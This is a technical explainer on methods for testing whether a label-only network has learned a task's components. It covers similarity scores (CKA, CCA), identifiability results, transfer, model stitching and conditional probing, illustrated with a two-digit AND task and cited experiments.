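Two networks can both encode A and B perfectly and still have a very low similarity score. Suppose each has one ReLU unit for A and one for B. Multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten makes its activation ten times larger without changing the network's output for any image. If we do this to A's unit in the first network and B's unit in the second, the two layers are (10*a*, *b*) and (*a*, 10*b*), and their CKA is 200/10,001, or 0.02. A network that encodes only the AND label has a higher CKA with the second network, 0.34.

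This ratio is extreme. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy feature had about ten times the variance of the hard one, or about three times the amplitude. At that ratio, two networks that favoured opposite components would have a CKA of 0.20. Most pairs of networks probably favour the same component, so such low scores should be uncommon. But the task allows them, so a low score counts against a label-only network only to the extent that something else limits the representations it could have.

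### How much freedom the task leaves

Braun and colleagues analyze this freedom in two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input *x* by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations and then by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden layer but not the output. The hidden layer can also encode input directions that do not affect the output. In one example, where the task is to learn where items belong in a hierarchy, they choose weights that solve the task while the items' hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant. Requiring robustness to noisy inputs or low error on new data does not rule out such solutions.

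The solutions to a task with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same image-to-image similarities. Their hidden layers differ only by a rotation or reflection, which CKA ignores. Weight decay, a common training method, penalises this sum, so it should push networks towards these solutions.

However, the similarities are fixed only for networks with the same training targets, and a label-only network and a component-supervised one have different targets. For example, if a linear network receives A and B directly and has to output the number of 1s, the smallest-weight solution encodes only A + B. The smallest-weight solution for outputting A and B separately encodes both, and the CKA between the two networks is 0.71. If the first network also encoded A − B in its hidden layer but ignored it in its output, its answers would stay the same but the CKA would rise, reaching 1 when A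 + B and A − B had equal amplitude.

### What identical outputs guarantee

Nonlinear networks have a stronger guarantee for their last hidden layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks that choose among several classes. Let *f*(*x*) be the activations of the last hidden layer, which has *M* units, and let *g*(*y*) be the output weights for class *y*. The network's score for a class, called a logit, is the dot product of *f*(*x*) and *g*(*y*), and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For any two classes:

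log [*p*(*y*₁ | *x*) / *p*(*y*₂ | *x*)] = (*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂)) · *f*(*x*)

If two networks give the same probabilities for every input, the left side is the same for both, so the right side must be too. Each pair of classes therefore gives one linear equation relating the two hidden layers. Solving *M* independent equations for one layer in terms of the other gives *f*(*x*) = A*f*′(*x*) for some invertible matrix A. Researchers call such representations identifiable up to a linear map.

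The requirement for *M* independent equations is called the diversity condition, and meeting it takes at least *M* + 1 classes. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 easily meets the condition, because its classes are about 50,000 tokens and its representation has on the order of thousands of dimensions.

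A single yes-or-no label constrains the representation very little. The label's probability fixes only one weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so in a layer with 100 units, the activations can vary freely along the other 99 dimensions. Two networks could therefore give exactly the same probabilities even if one computes the AND label from separate signals for A and B and the other has only a signal for the label itself.

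A component-supervised network with separate outputs for A and B gives two equations. If its last layer has two units, any other such network with the same probabilities must match it up to a linear map. This supports a high ceiling between two reference networks, at least for CCA. CKA could still be low, because the linear map may stretch one component, as in the example that scored 0.02. The theorem doesn't link a reference network to a label-only network, because their outputs differ.

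### Why nearly identical outputs are not enough

Trained networks rarely give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the last layers of two networks can be far from linearly related even when the difference in their probabilities is tiny. They measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are equal and is closely related to the usual training loss for classifiers.

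Their proof rearranges the classes within the layer. Suppose two networks classify the digit images with a single output that names one of the four digit combinations, and the last layer of each has two units. Each network places the four combinations at the corners of a square. In the first network, the first unit encodes A and the second encodes B. The second network swaps the corners for "1 and 0" and "1 and 1", so its second unit encodes the XOR instead of B.

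If the right combination's logit exceeds those of the neighbouring corners by 10 and that of the opposite corner by 20, both networks give the right answer a probability of 0.9999. Their outputs differ only in which wrong answers get a probability of about 0.00005 and which one gets practically none. The KL divergence between their outputs is about 0.0005, but the CKA between their representations is 0.5. The best linear probe for B is perfect on the first network and right 75% of the time on the second, even though both networks identify every combination.

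This can't happen in the last layer of a reference with separate linear outputs for A and B, because each output is a linear probe for its component. It can happen in earlier layers, or in a reference that treats each combination as a class.

In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing the size of the output weights reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation stayed at 0.001 or below. They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The cluster of truck images lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in another. The two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their average CCA correlation was only 0.55.

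The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence than the proof. The two networks had similar overall performance, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their probabilities weren't close. Their last layers also had just two units, which leaves little room to arrange ten classes. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

### Matching logits instead of probabilities

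*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a 2026 follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, shows that a stricter comparison of outputs, the logit distance, restores the guarantee. This distance is the square root of the average squared difference between two networks' logits. When it is small enough, the average CCA correlation must be close to 1, and any feature that is linearly readable in one network must be nearly linearly readable in the other. In the digit example, the logit distance is about 14, so it reveals the swap that barely shows up in the KL divergence.

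A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if neither network gives any class a probability below some minimum τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. If τ is 0.001, this factor is about 190,000, so the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.000005 to guarantee a squared logit distance below 1, and few trained networks will agree this closely.

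Nielsen and colleagues trained student networks to imitate a teacher's predictions, a method called distillation. On CIFAR-100, students that matched the teacher's probabilities had an average CCA correlation of 0.52 with the teacher, compared with about 0.76 for students that matched its logits. The two groups had similar accuracies, 48% and 49%.

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to a comparison of label-only and component-supervised networks. It used generated pictures of birds from 33 classes, each made with one of 33 attribute values, such as a particular crest colour. The teacher trained on both the classes and the attributes. Students that matched its probabilities classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes on them recovered the attributes only slightly more often than the 3% expected by chance. For one kind of logit-matching student, the probes'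 accuracy was 17 percentage points below the teacher's.

In this case, low similarity to the teacher correctly indicated a loss of linearly readable attributes, although the attributes may still have been present in a less accessible form. Ordinary label training gives a network even less information than these students received, since it supplies only the right class and not the teacher's probabilities for the wrong ones.

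These results apply only to the last hidden layer and the output weights. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem.

### Minimal solutions to hard tasks

*Contravariance Theory* tries to extend the guarantee to earlier layers. Its central idea is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them without unnecessary units should resemble each other. It measures difficulty by the smallest number of nonlinear units that a layer needs to solve the task.

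The first theorem shows that if two networks match up to a linear map at two successive layers, before the nonlinearity is applied, then every unit the task uses in one network must match a unit in the other, apart from its scale. This is because a ReLU's output bends where the unit switches on, and a linear map can't remove the bend. If the two networks' units bent in different places, their next layers wouldn't match up to a linear map.

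The second theorem requires a match only at the last layer. If every layer is minimal, meaning roughly that no unit duplicates what others do, the match extends backwards one layer at a time. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weight settings. Another version of the theorem allows small errors in the match at the last layer.

The theory assumes that real networks are close to minimal and that training doesn't steer them towards the exceptions. Its authors say both assumptions still need testing. Even if both hold, CKA can be low, because the theorems don't determine how many copies of each unit a network has or how large its activations are.

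More basically, the backward extension needs two networks that already match at the last layer, and label-only and component-supervised networks have different targets. The theory also implies little when the task is easy. Recognising handwritten digits may constrain the early layers, but combining two digits into one label takes very few units. With only four combinations, the inputs don't vary enough to determine where each unit bends, so XOR can have several small solutions with unrelated hidden layers.

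The theory suggests that researchers should record activations at the same stage, either before or after the ReLU, for the comparison, the floor and the ceiling. In measurements the paper reproduces, AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds came close to matching linearly before each nonlinearity but matched much less well after it. Recording activations after the ReLU could therefore be enough to lower the score.

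### Irrelevant activity

A label-only network may also encode both components along with a lot of unrelated activity. Suppose two networks have the same two-dimensional representation, but one also has many units of strong random noise. With 10,000 images, the bound from *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* limits their CKA to at most about 0.014.

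Linear regression can detect the shared part, but only in one direction. It predicts the clean network's activations perfectly from the noisy network's, because it can give the noise units zero weight. In the other direction, it explains only about 0.02% of the variance, because the clean network has no information about the noise. To find out whether a label-only network contains what the reference contains, researchers should therefore predict the reference's activations from the label-only network's and test the regression on held-out images. A poor fit is still ambiguous, since the reference may have irrelevant activity of its own.

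In the same paper, the researchers trained networks that solve a task in unusual ways. In one task, a recurrent network receives two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one to add up. Forty networks with different seeds and starting weights all learned essentially the same solution, and each network's activations predicted the others' well. The researchers then trained further networks with a penalty for having activations that predicted those of the earlier networks.

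The first of these networks learned to use oscillations instead of the stable states found in the ordinary networks. Its activations predicted the ordinary networks' activations much less well. A linear decoder read the cue less accurately from this network, but a nonlinear decoder recovered it about as accurately as a linear one did from the ordinary networks. The network needs the cue to do the task, so it had learned this component despite its low similarity to the ordinary networks and its weaker linear probe result.

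The forty ordinary networks, however, agreed closely without any pressure to do so, while the unusual solutions needed a special penalty and usually performed slightly worse under the training conditions. An unexpectedly low score therefore deserves attention when the networks share a task and training method, but it is weaker evidence when their targets differ.

### More labels and different activation functions

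More labels constrain the last layer more, but how much depends on which labels they are. In the next table, an idealised last layer has one unit for each label, with a value of 0 or 1. The reference encodes A and B equally, and the test set has equal numbers of all four combinations.

| Labels the network has to output | CKA with reference (A, B) | Components a linear probe can read perfectly |
|---|---|---|
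| Both digits are 1 | 0.47 | none |
| Both are 1; at least one is 1 | 0.63 | none |
| Both are 1; only the left is 1 | 0.63 | A |
| Both are 1; only the left is 1; only the right is 1 | 0.74 | A and B |

The second and third networks have the same score, but only the third has learned to detect when the left digit is 1. When exactly one digit is 1, the second can't distinguish whether it is the left or the right. The last network was never trained directly on the components, but it makes both explicit, because A is the sum of its first two outputs and B is the sum of its first and third. Yet it scores only slightly higher than a network that encodes A alone, which scores 0.71.

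Park's city networks also became more alike when they were trained on more tasks. A label-only network is trained on only one, so other aspects of its design have more influence on what information it keeps.

The activation function can affect how similar the two networks' representations are. In experiments by Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, distinctions that the label didn't require became easier to decode during training with ReLU units and harder with tanh units. If digit networks behave the same way, a tanh network trained on AND should move closer to the label-only score of 0.47, while a ReLU network with the same accuracy may keep A and B separate. Researchers who compare a tanh label-only network with a ReLU reference could mistake this difference for an effect of the labels, so both networks should use the same activation function.

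## What do transfer and stitching between the two networks show?

Similarity scores can be low even when two layers contain the same information. Transfer and stitching instead test whether the label-only network's layers can help produce the component-supervised network's outputs, A and B. Both methods train a new part, so researchers have to separate what the label-only network already contained from what the new part learned.

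### Reusing the label-only network's layers

For a transfer test, researchers cut the label-only network at one layer and replace everything after it with new outputs for A and B. They train these outputs on images with known component values and measure their accuracy on other images. They repeat this with different numbers of training images, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, to see how much data the network needs. They also run the test on the component-supervised network and on an untrained one. If the label-only network needs almost as little data as the component-supervised one, its layers probably held the components in a form that the new outputs could easily use. If it needs as much as the untrained one, training on the label hardly helped.

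Researchers can freeze the remaining layers or fine-tune them by letting their weights change too. With frozen layers and a linear output, transfer is the same as linear probing. A new part with its own hidden layers can also recover components that are decodable but not explicit.

Fine-tuning can create a component that was absent. Suppose the last layer of an AND network encodes only the label. If the layers stay frozen, a new output added to that layer can get A right only 75% of the time, however many images it is trained on. Fine-tuning uses the errors on A to change the earlier layers too, and these still receive the whole image. Given enough images, the network will learn to recognise the left digit, but so will an untrained network. High accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the component was already present, and the amount of data needed is more informative.

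Even a large saving in data may have little to do with the components. Any network trained on handwritten digits will probably learn to detect strokes, which helps it recognise A. A useful control is a network trained on an unrelated label for the same images, such as whether the strokes are thick. The same control would be useful in transfer tests on medical images, such as those researchers have run on chest X-rays.

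Tests on frozen layers also need an untrained network as a baseline, because a linear output can classify accurately even from untrained layers. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained linear outputs on untrained ResNet-18 networks to recognise the ten handwritten digits. Accuracy was about 98% from the early layers and 83% from the last one.

The best-known study of transfer between tasks is *Taskonomy* by Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018), which covered 26 visual tasks on indoor scenes. They froze a network trained on one task, trained a small network on top of it to perform another, and used the results to map which tasks help with which others. Later methods, such as LEEP (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020), estimate transfer without training a new output. LEEP uses the old network's output probabilities. It would be a poor choice here because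 an AND network outputs only the probability of the label, so LEEP would not measure what else its hidden layers contain.

Transfer in the other direction, from the component-supervised network to the label, tests a different claim. It measures how easily the label can be predicted from that network's layers and does not involve the label-only network.

### How stitching works

Stitching uses the late layers of an existing network where transfer would train a new output. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed it in 2021 as a way to compare networks. It works as follows:

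1. Cut both networks at a chosen layer. Keep the early layers of one, the sender, and the late layers of the other, the receiver.
2. Freeze both parts and put a small stitching layer between them. In image networks, this is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image. It can mix features but can't move information from one position to another.
3. Train only the stitching layer, usually so that the combined network gives the right answers.
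4. Compare the combined network's accuracy on new images with the receiver's own accuracy. Researchers usually call the two networks compatible at that layer if the combined network does about as well.

Testing whether the label-only network learned the components requires stitching its early layers to the late layers of the component-supervised network. If the stitched network outputs A and B correctly, the label-only network's early layers supply enough information for those late layers to do so.

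The reverse direction tests whether the label-only network's late layers can compute the label from a representation of the components. Success doesn't show that the network's own early layers produce such a representation. For example, if the label is A AND B, a network that outputs the label can easily use a layer that encodes A and B, but a network that outputs A and B separately can't recover them from a layer that encodes only the label. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* finds that stitching results often depend on the direction and recommends testing both.

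### Stitching networks that use different information

Many researchers have taken successful stitching as evidence that two networks capture similar information. Smith and colleagues tested this by training one ResNet-18 to name handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds and another to name the colour of plain patches. They then trained the stitching layer on images in which each digit always had its own background colour, so either feature gave the right answer.

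The digit network alone classified 97.8% of these images correctly. When the colour network was the sender and the two were joined before the first block of layers, accuracy rose to 99.9%. The networks were therefore compatible by the usual criterion, although one had learned about shapes and the other had never been trained on a shape. With the digit network as the sender, accuracy rose from 68.6% for the colour network alone to 98.5%. Because accuracy rose in both directions, the rise is not a reliable sign that the sender has the better representation, as some researchers take it to be. If it were, each network's representation would be better than the other's.

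The colour network's early layers might still have passed on the shape of the digits. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a receiver trained on greyscale digits, then trained and tested the stitching layer only on colour patches. The combined network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried. For instance, it classified red patches as "0", although the images contained no digits.

They then replaced the sender network with ten random activation patterns, one per class, and made thousands of noisy copies of each. These copies could also be stitched into the digit network with full compatibility. The next table gives results for larger ResNet-50 networks. The shape-trained network learned from a version of ImageNet with altered textures, which forced it to rely more on shape.

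| Sender | Receiver | Stitched at the earliest layer | Stitched before the output layer | Receiver's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise, 1,000 classes | ImageNet network | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet network, 10 classes | Birdsong network | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet network | Shape-trained network | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Shape-trained network | ImageNet network | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

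So stitching doesn't always succeed, especially at early layers. In the noise and birdsong experiments, the stitching layer also trained on a task that the receiver had never learned, which researchers don't normally do. Those experiments show what a stitching layer can do, but not how often ordinary comparisons mislead. The experiment with coloured digits is more worrying because it followed the usual procedure.

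### Why separable clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues argue that stitching only requires the sender's activations to form a separate cluster for each class. The stitching layer can then move each cluster to a place where the receiver already gives the desired answer. It makes no difference whether the clusters come from shapes, colours or random numbers. When Smith and colleagues spread out the noise clusters so that they were harder to separate, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. They also stitched a digit network to itself so that images of a 7 produced the answer "8", although this worked mainly in the later layers.

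The sender doesn't always need to be trained either. Colour patches passed through an untrained ResNet-18 remained separable, and stitching them into the greyscale digit network again gave 100% at every layer.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had already found signs of the problem in *Model Stitching*, where they joined small ResNets at many combinations of layers. A sender's layer worked well with every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, even when the two were far apart. They suggested that the stitching layer might need to pass on only the class, or that it might produce unusual activations that happen to lead to the right answer. Their tests of the second explanation were inconclusive.

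Stitching a label-only network into another network that outputs the label gives almost no evidence about components, because a sender that encodes only the AND label already has the two clusters required for stitching to succeed.

### Matching activations instead of answers

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) blame the training of the stitching layer. They propose direct matching, which ignores the labels. Like the regression between networks described earlier, it fits a linear map that predicts the receiver's normal activations from the sender's. Researchers can then measure either the remaining error or the combined network's accuracy.

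Balogh and Jelasity tested both approaches on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers. They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching layers across networks and checked whether each measure rated a layer as most similar to itself. The table shows how often each measure succeeded.

| Measure | Same layer, ResNet | Same layer, transformer | Other ResNet | Other transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
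| Stitching trained on the label | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, remaining error | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Training on the label started from the direct-matching solution, which passes the same-layer test, so the training caused the failures in the first row. Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to recognise activations unlike those the receiver normally has. In most cases, the detectors almost perfectly separated the label-trained stitching layer's output from normal activations. Direct matching produced normal-looking activations whenever its accuracy was high. These results support Hernandez and colleagues' second explanation.

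Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove that a good direct match guarantees successful stitching. Let *R* be the receiver's own mean squared error, *D* the mean squared error of the direct match, and κ the largest factor by which the receiver's late layers can magnify a difference between activations. Their bound can be written as:

√(stitching error) ≤ √*R* + κ√*D*

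If the match is perfect, *D* is zero and stitching doesn't reduce performance. If κ is large, even a small mismatch could have a large effect. But stitching can also succeed when the activations match badly, as with the coloured digits.

Insulla and colleagues describe this as a bound based on kernel alignment, the idea behind CKA, but a CKA score doesn't determine *D*. In the earlier digit example, CKA gave almost the same score to the network with A at ten times the amplitude of B and the network with only A. A linear map can turn the first into the reference exactly, so *D* is zero. No map can recover B from the second, so *D* equals B's entire variance. Direct matching can therefore reveal a missing component that barely changes the CKA score.

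But like CKA, the total error *D* can hide a component with little variance in the receiver. Checking the combined network's accuracy on A and B separately avoids this problem.

### Using images that the sender can't distinguish

Direct matching doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. If each colour always appears with the same digit, a map from colour clusters to digit clusters can match the receiver's activations fairly well. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, therefore also test whether images that have the same representation in the sender have the same representation in the receiver.

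They start with an image of random noise and adjust its pixels over 200 steps until the sender's activations at the chosen layer nearly match those for a real image. They do this for every training image and train the stitching layer on the resulting artificial images. The targets are the receiver's own activations or output probabilities for those artificial images. Finally, they test the combined network on real images.

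If a sender encodes only the AND label, a receiver trained on the component features could classify an artificial image as "0 and 1" even though the image was made to match the sender's activations for a picture of two 0s. The stitching layer would then have to produce different outputs from the same activations, which is impossible, so its performance should fall. Training the stitching layer on the original image's label would remove this conflict, which is why the method needs targets from the receiver.

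In one experiment, Athanasiadis and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 photographs as the receiver. The four senders were the same network, a network with a different seed, a network trained mostly without labels, and a network trained on photographs with a coloured pixel that revealed the class. They measured how closely the combined network's output probabilities agreed with the receiver's. With ordinary stitching, agreement was high in the deep layers for all four senders, even with direct matching. With the artificial images, agreement quickly fell to chance for the sender that relied on the pixel. It also fell faster for the network trained mostly without labels than for the one that differed only in its seed.

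Another experiment tested whether the stitching layer could use a shortcut that neither network had learned. The sender had trained on different photographs, and the coloured pixels appeared only in the images used for stitching. Ordinary stitching relied on these pixels. Athanasiadis and colleagues measured this reliance by moving the pixels to the wrong classes and recording how far agreement fell. With the artificial images, the drop was much smaller and often close to zero, though some reliance remained in transformers when the targets were output probabilities.

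These results show that the method improves shortcut detection. But Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of how similar two networks are, and they studied only image classifiers. One version of the method also failed a basic check because it couldn't stitch a large vision transformer to itself.

For component comparisons, the method may also be too strict. Even networks that differ only in their seeds can respond differently to the artificial images, which don't look like real photographs. A label-only network that represents both components could also score low just because it doesn't respond to stroke thickness. A low score therefore wouldn't show that a component is missing, though a high score would be strong evidence of similar processing.

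### A receiver that outputs the components

Smith and colleagues' objection is weaker when the receiver outputs A and B. To get both right, the combined network has to distinguish all four digit combinations, so two clusters, one for each label value, are not enough. The next table gives the best possible accuracies when all four combinations are equally common and the stitching layer joins the last hidden layers of two networks, so that only linear steps follow.

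| Content of the sender's layer | Output: AND label | Output: A | Output: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND label | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Grey margin that always matches the AND label | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| A only | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| B and the XOR | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| A and B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Using a receiver for the AND label, we can't tell four of these five senders apart, but a receiver for the components lets us pick out the sender that makes both components explicit. If stitching works for A and B, it should also work for the AND label, which depends only on them, but success on the label doesn't guarantee success on A and B. The 75% in the first row comes entirely from the label, so researchers also need to test each component among images with the same label.

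At the last hidden layer, however, stitching provides no more information than an ordinary linear probe. Insulla and colleagues prove that when the rest of the receiver is linear, the lowest stitching error equals the lowest error of a linear probe trained directly on the sender. The component-supervised network's weights then don't affect this error, as long as they keep its outputs for A and B distinct.

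At earlier layers, the receiver matters because its remaining layers can perform further computation. Smith and colleagues describe the stitching layer and receiver together as a complex but fixed probe. If stitching succeeds, the sender contains enough information about A and B for this probe to recover them, but the components may not have been explicit. An untrained sender might also succeed, since a linear output could recognise most digits from even the last layer of an untrained ResNet-18.

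A shortcut such as the grey margin can still substitute for a component, so the images used to train the stitching layer must be balanced in the same way as the test images used for similarity scores.

Direct matching has the practical advantage that researchers can fit the map on images without component labels and use labels only to test the outputs for A and B. But the fit still depends on the receiver's activations, so the receiver's mistakes and shortcuts can affect the result.

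Low accuracy is informative only if the same procedure works for a sender known to have learned the components. Balogh and Jelasity consider label-trained stitching suitable for showing a lack of similarity, but Smith and colleagues point out that a failure may just mean training didn't find a good map. Stitching a second component-supervised network, trained from a different seed, into the same receiver would help distinguish these explanations. If that works but the label-only sender fails on B, B is probably missing from that sender's layer or present in a form that the stitching layer and receiver can't use.

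## How much of a component probe's accuracy comes from the label?

A stitched network can get A right 75% of the time from a layer that encodes only the AND label, and a linear probe on that layer does equally well, even though the layer does not separately encode the left digit. Label leakage is probe accuracy on a component that comes only from the component's correlation with the label. (Concept leakage, in which a bottleneck model passes on more than its named components, is a different problem.) Label leakage also occurs with real labels. For example, a knee's arthritis grade depends partly on bone spurs, so a probe that uses only the grade will predict bone spurs better than chance.

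### What the label reveals about a component

A is 1 in half the images, so guessing it without the label is right 50% of the time. A quarter of the images have an AND label of 1, and A is 1 in all of them. The other three quarters have a label of 0, and A is 0 in two-thirds of them. Guessing that A equals the label is therefore right in ¼ + ¾ × ⅔ = 75% of cases.

The same calculation can be done in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a question with two equally likely answers. A label of 1 leaves no uncertainty about A. A label of 0 leaves 0.918 bits, because A is then 1 a third of the time. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 0.918 = 0.69 bits, so the label carries 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits about A. The XOR label carries none, since A is 1 in half of the images whichever value the label has.

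| Label | Accuracy on A from the label alone | Information about A |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 50% | 0 bits |
| AND of three digits | 62.5% | 0.14 bits |
| AND of two digits | 75% | 0.31 bits |
| Number of 1s in two digits | 75% | 0.50 bits |

The last two labels give the same accuracy but different amounts of information. A count of 0 or 2 determines A, while a count of 1 gives no information about it. A probe's log loss is therefore worth reporting alongside its accuracy, because it reflects how confident the predictions are.

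### Probing images that share a label

The simplest remedy is a within-class probe, which researchers train and test only on images with the same label. If the layer encodes only the label, its activations don't vary within the class, and the probe can only predict the more common value of A.

In terms of information, with R for the representation and Y for the label, the quantity of interest is:

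I(R; A | Y) = I(R, Y; A) − I(Y; A)

The first term on the right is the information about A in the layer and the label together, and the second is the information in the label alone. If the layer encodes A perfectly, the difference is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 bits for AND and 1 bit for XOR.

These formulas count all the information that any method could read from the layer, including information that a probe may be unable to extract in practice. Even an untrained network has the full 0.69 bits if it loses no information about the image. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract.

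Their method trains two probes for the same property. One receives a baseline and the representation, and the other receives the baseline and a row of zeros. The difference in their performance is what the representation adds. If performance is measured with log loss, this difference estimates I(R; A | Y) for that family of probes. In a component comparison, the baseline is the label.

Conditional probing is not equivalent to training one probe on the label and another on the layer, then subtracting their scores. Suppose a layer has one unit that is 1 only when the left digit is 1 and the right digit is 0. That unit alone predicts A 75% of the time, as does the AND label, so subtraction gives zero. But the unit and the label together predict A perfectly, since A is their sum. Conditional probing therefore measures a gain of 25 percentage points, or 0.69 bits, from the layer.

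Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this in two older language models, ELMo and RoBERTa. Their baseline was the models' own word vectors, which already encode each word's usual part of speech. When they subtracted the baseline, part-of-speech information appeared to fade in RoBERTa's later layers, but conditional probing showed that the information missing from the word vectors remained available much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend.

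### Conditioning ties the components together

Holding the label fixed removes leakage but changes the relationship between A and B. In the class "not both", the images show 00, 01 or 10, each a third of the time. A is 1 in only a third of them, so always guessing 0 for A is right 67% of the time. A within-class accuracy of 75% is therefore only 8 percentage points better than always guessing 0.

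As with similarity scores, keeping only these images gives A and B a correlation of −0.5. This is selection bias, because choosing images by a common consequence of A and B creates a correlation that the full set doesn't have. In the class "both", A and B are always 1, so there is nothing to probe. The effect is weaker with more components. For the AND of three digits, the correlation between any two of them in the class "not all" is −0.17.

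A probe for A can therefore use information about B. The next table gives the best possible results for ideal layers under the AND label. The last two accuracy columns are for probes trained and tested on only two of the three combinations.

| Content of the layer | All images (base rate 50%) | Class "not both" (base rate 67%) | 10 against 00 (base rate 50%) | 10 against 01 (base rate 50%) | I(R; A \| Y) |
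|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND label | 75% | 67% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| B only | 50% | 67% | 50% | 100% | 0.19 bits |
| Number of 1s | 75% | 67% | 100% | 50% | 0.19 bits |
| Only the left digit is 1 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.69 bits |
| A only, or A and B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.69 bits |

Ordinary accuracy can fail to show that a probe is using B to predict A. Within the class, a probe on a layer with only B doesn't beat the base rate, even though the layer has 0.19 bits of information about A. AUROC does show it. AUROC is the chance that a random image with the component gets a higher probe score than a random image without it. It is 0.5 for a useless probe whatever the base rate, and here it is 0.75. Researchers who balance A within the class, by using as many images of 10 as of 00 and 01 combined, would get an accuracy of 75%.

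The row for the number of 1s matters because a label-only network could easily represent that number. Its last layer may carry graded evidence for the label, with 10 and 01 closer to "both" than 00 is. That evidence varies among inputs with the same label, so holding the true label fixed doesn't remove it.

Researchers can test for both problems by breaking the result down by combination. Comparing 10 with 00 holds the right digit at 0, so B can't help. Comparing 10 with 01 holds the count at one, so the count can't help. The result is evidence about A itself only if the layer passes both comparisons.

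Another test is cross-condition generalisation. Alleman and colleagues train a linear classifier for one feature while the other features stay fixed, then test it with the other features at different values. For the AND label, a probe for A is trained on images whose right digit is 0 and tested on images whose right digit is 1. The label is 0 throughout training, so the probe can't learn to use it. A probe scores 100% on a layer with a separate unit for A, and 50% on a layer with only the label or only the count. The test is strict, because a network that represents the left digit might still fail if it represents it differently depending on the right one.

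Within-class probes are misleading for XOR because B determines A within each class: A equals B in the class "same" and is the opposite of B in the class "different". A layer that encodes only B would therefore get 100% on A. Rebalancing can't fix this, since each class contains only two combinations of A and B. But the XOR label on its own carries no information about A, so there is no leakage to remove, and an ordinary linear probe on equal numbers of all four combinations is the better choice. It gets only 50% on A from a layer that encodes only B. Conditional probing with a single linear probe is also safe, because no weighted sum of B and the label predicts A better than guessing, as measured by log loss.

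However the images are chosen, if the label and B stay fixed while A varies, A makes no difference to the label on those images. For AND, these are the images with a 0 on the right, where a network could ignore the left digit and still be correct. A network might distinguish left digits only when the right digit is 1. It would then fail the comparison of 10 with 00, even though it depends on A whenever A affects the label. A poor within-class result therefore doesn't show that the network computes the label without using A, though a good one is evidence that the layer contains A.

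Misleading accuracy can come from sources other than the label and the other components. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes for visual concepts can be highly accurate while relying entirely on spurious correlations. Probes in later layers tended to be more accurate but sometimes matched the intended concept less well. Researchers therefore also need to balance suspected shortcuts, such as the grey margin, within the class.

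### When every image in a class has the same annotation

Annotating components image by image is expensive, so some datasets list them once per class. A bird species might be listed with "black wings", and every photograph of that species then gets that annotation. This makes the component a function of the label, so I(R; A | Y) is zero for every layer, including those of a component-supervised network. An ordinary probe can still reach 100% accuracy by identifying the species, because the species determines the annotation.

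Within-class probing can't work on such data. One alternative is to train the probe on some species and test it on others. If a layer only keeps each species in its own arbitrary cluster, the probe has no basis for predicting a new species' wing colour. If the probe succeeds, the layer must represent something that species with black wings have in common. This may not be wing colour, since related species share many features, so it helps to choose test species whose relatives in the training set have wings of a different colour.

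Annotating some of the images individually is more reliable. Photographs of birds with hidden wings or unusual plumage provide the variation that the class list leaves out. A few hundred images may be enough to test a probe, even if the probe has to be trained on the inherited annotations.

### Two reference networks as a scale

A within-class accuracy needs to be compared with the accuracy on an untrained network, which measures what random layers pass on, and on a network trained on the component. In a made-up example, a probe for A on images labelled "not both" gets 80% on the label-only network, 70% on an untrained network and 95% on a component-supervised network. The label-only network is 10 points above the untrained network and 15 points below the component-supervised one, so it is 40% of the way between them. All three figures must come from the same images, layer and type of probe.

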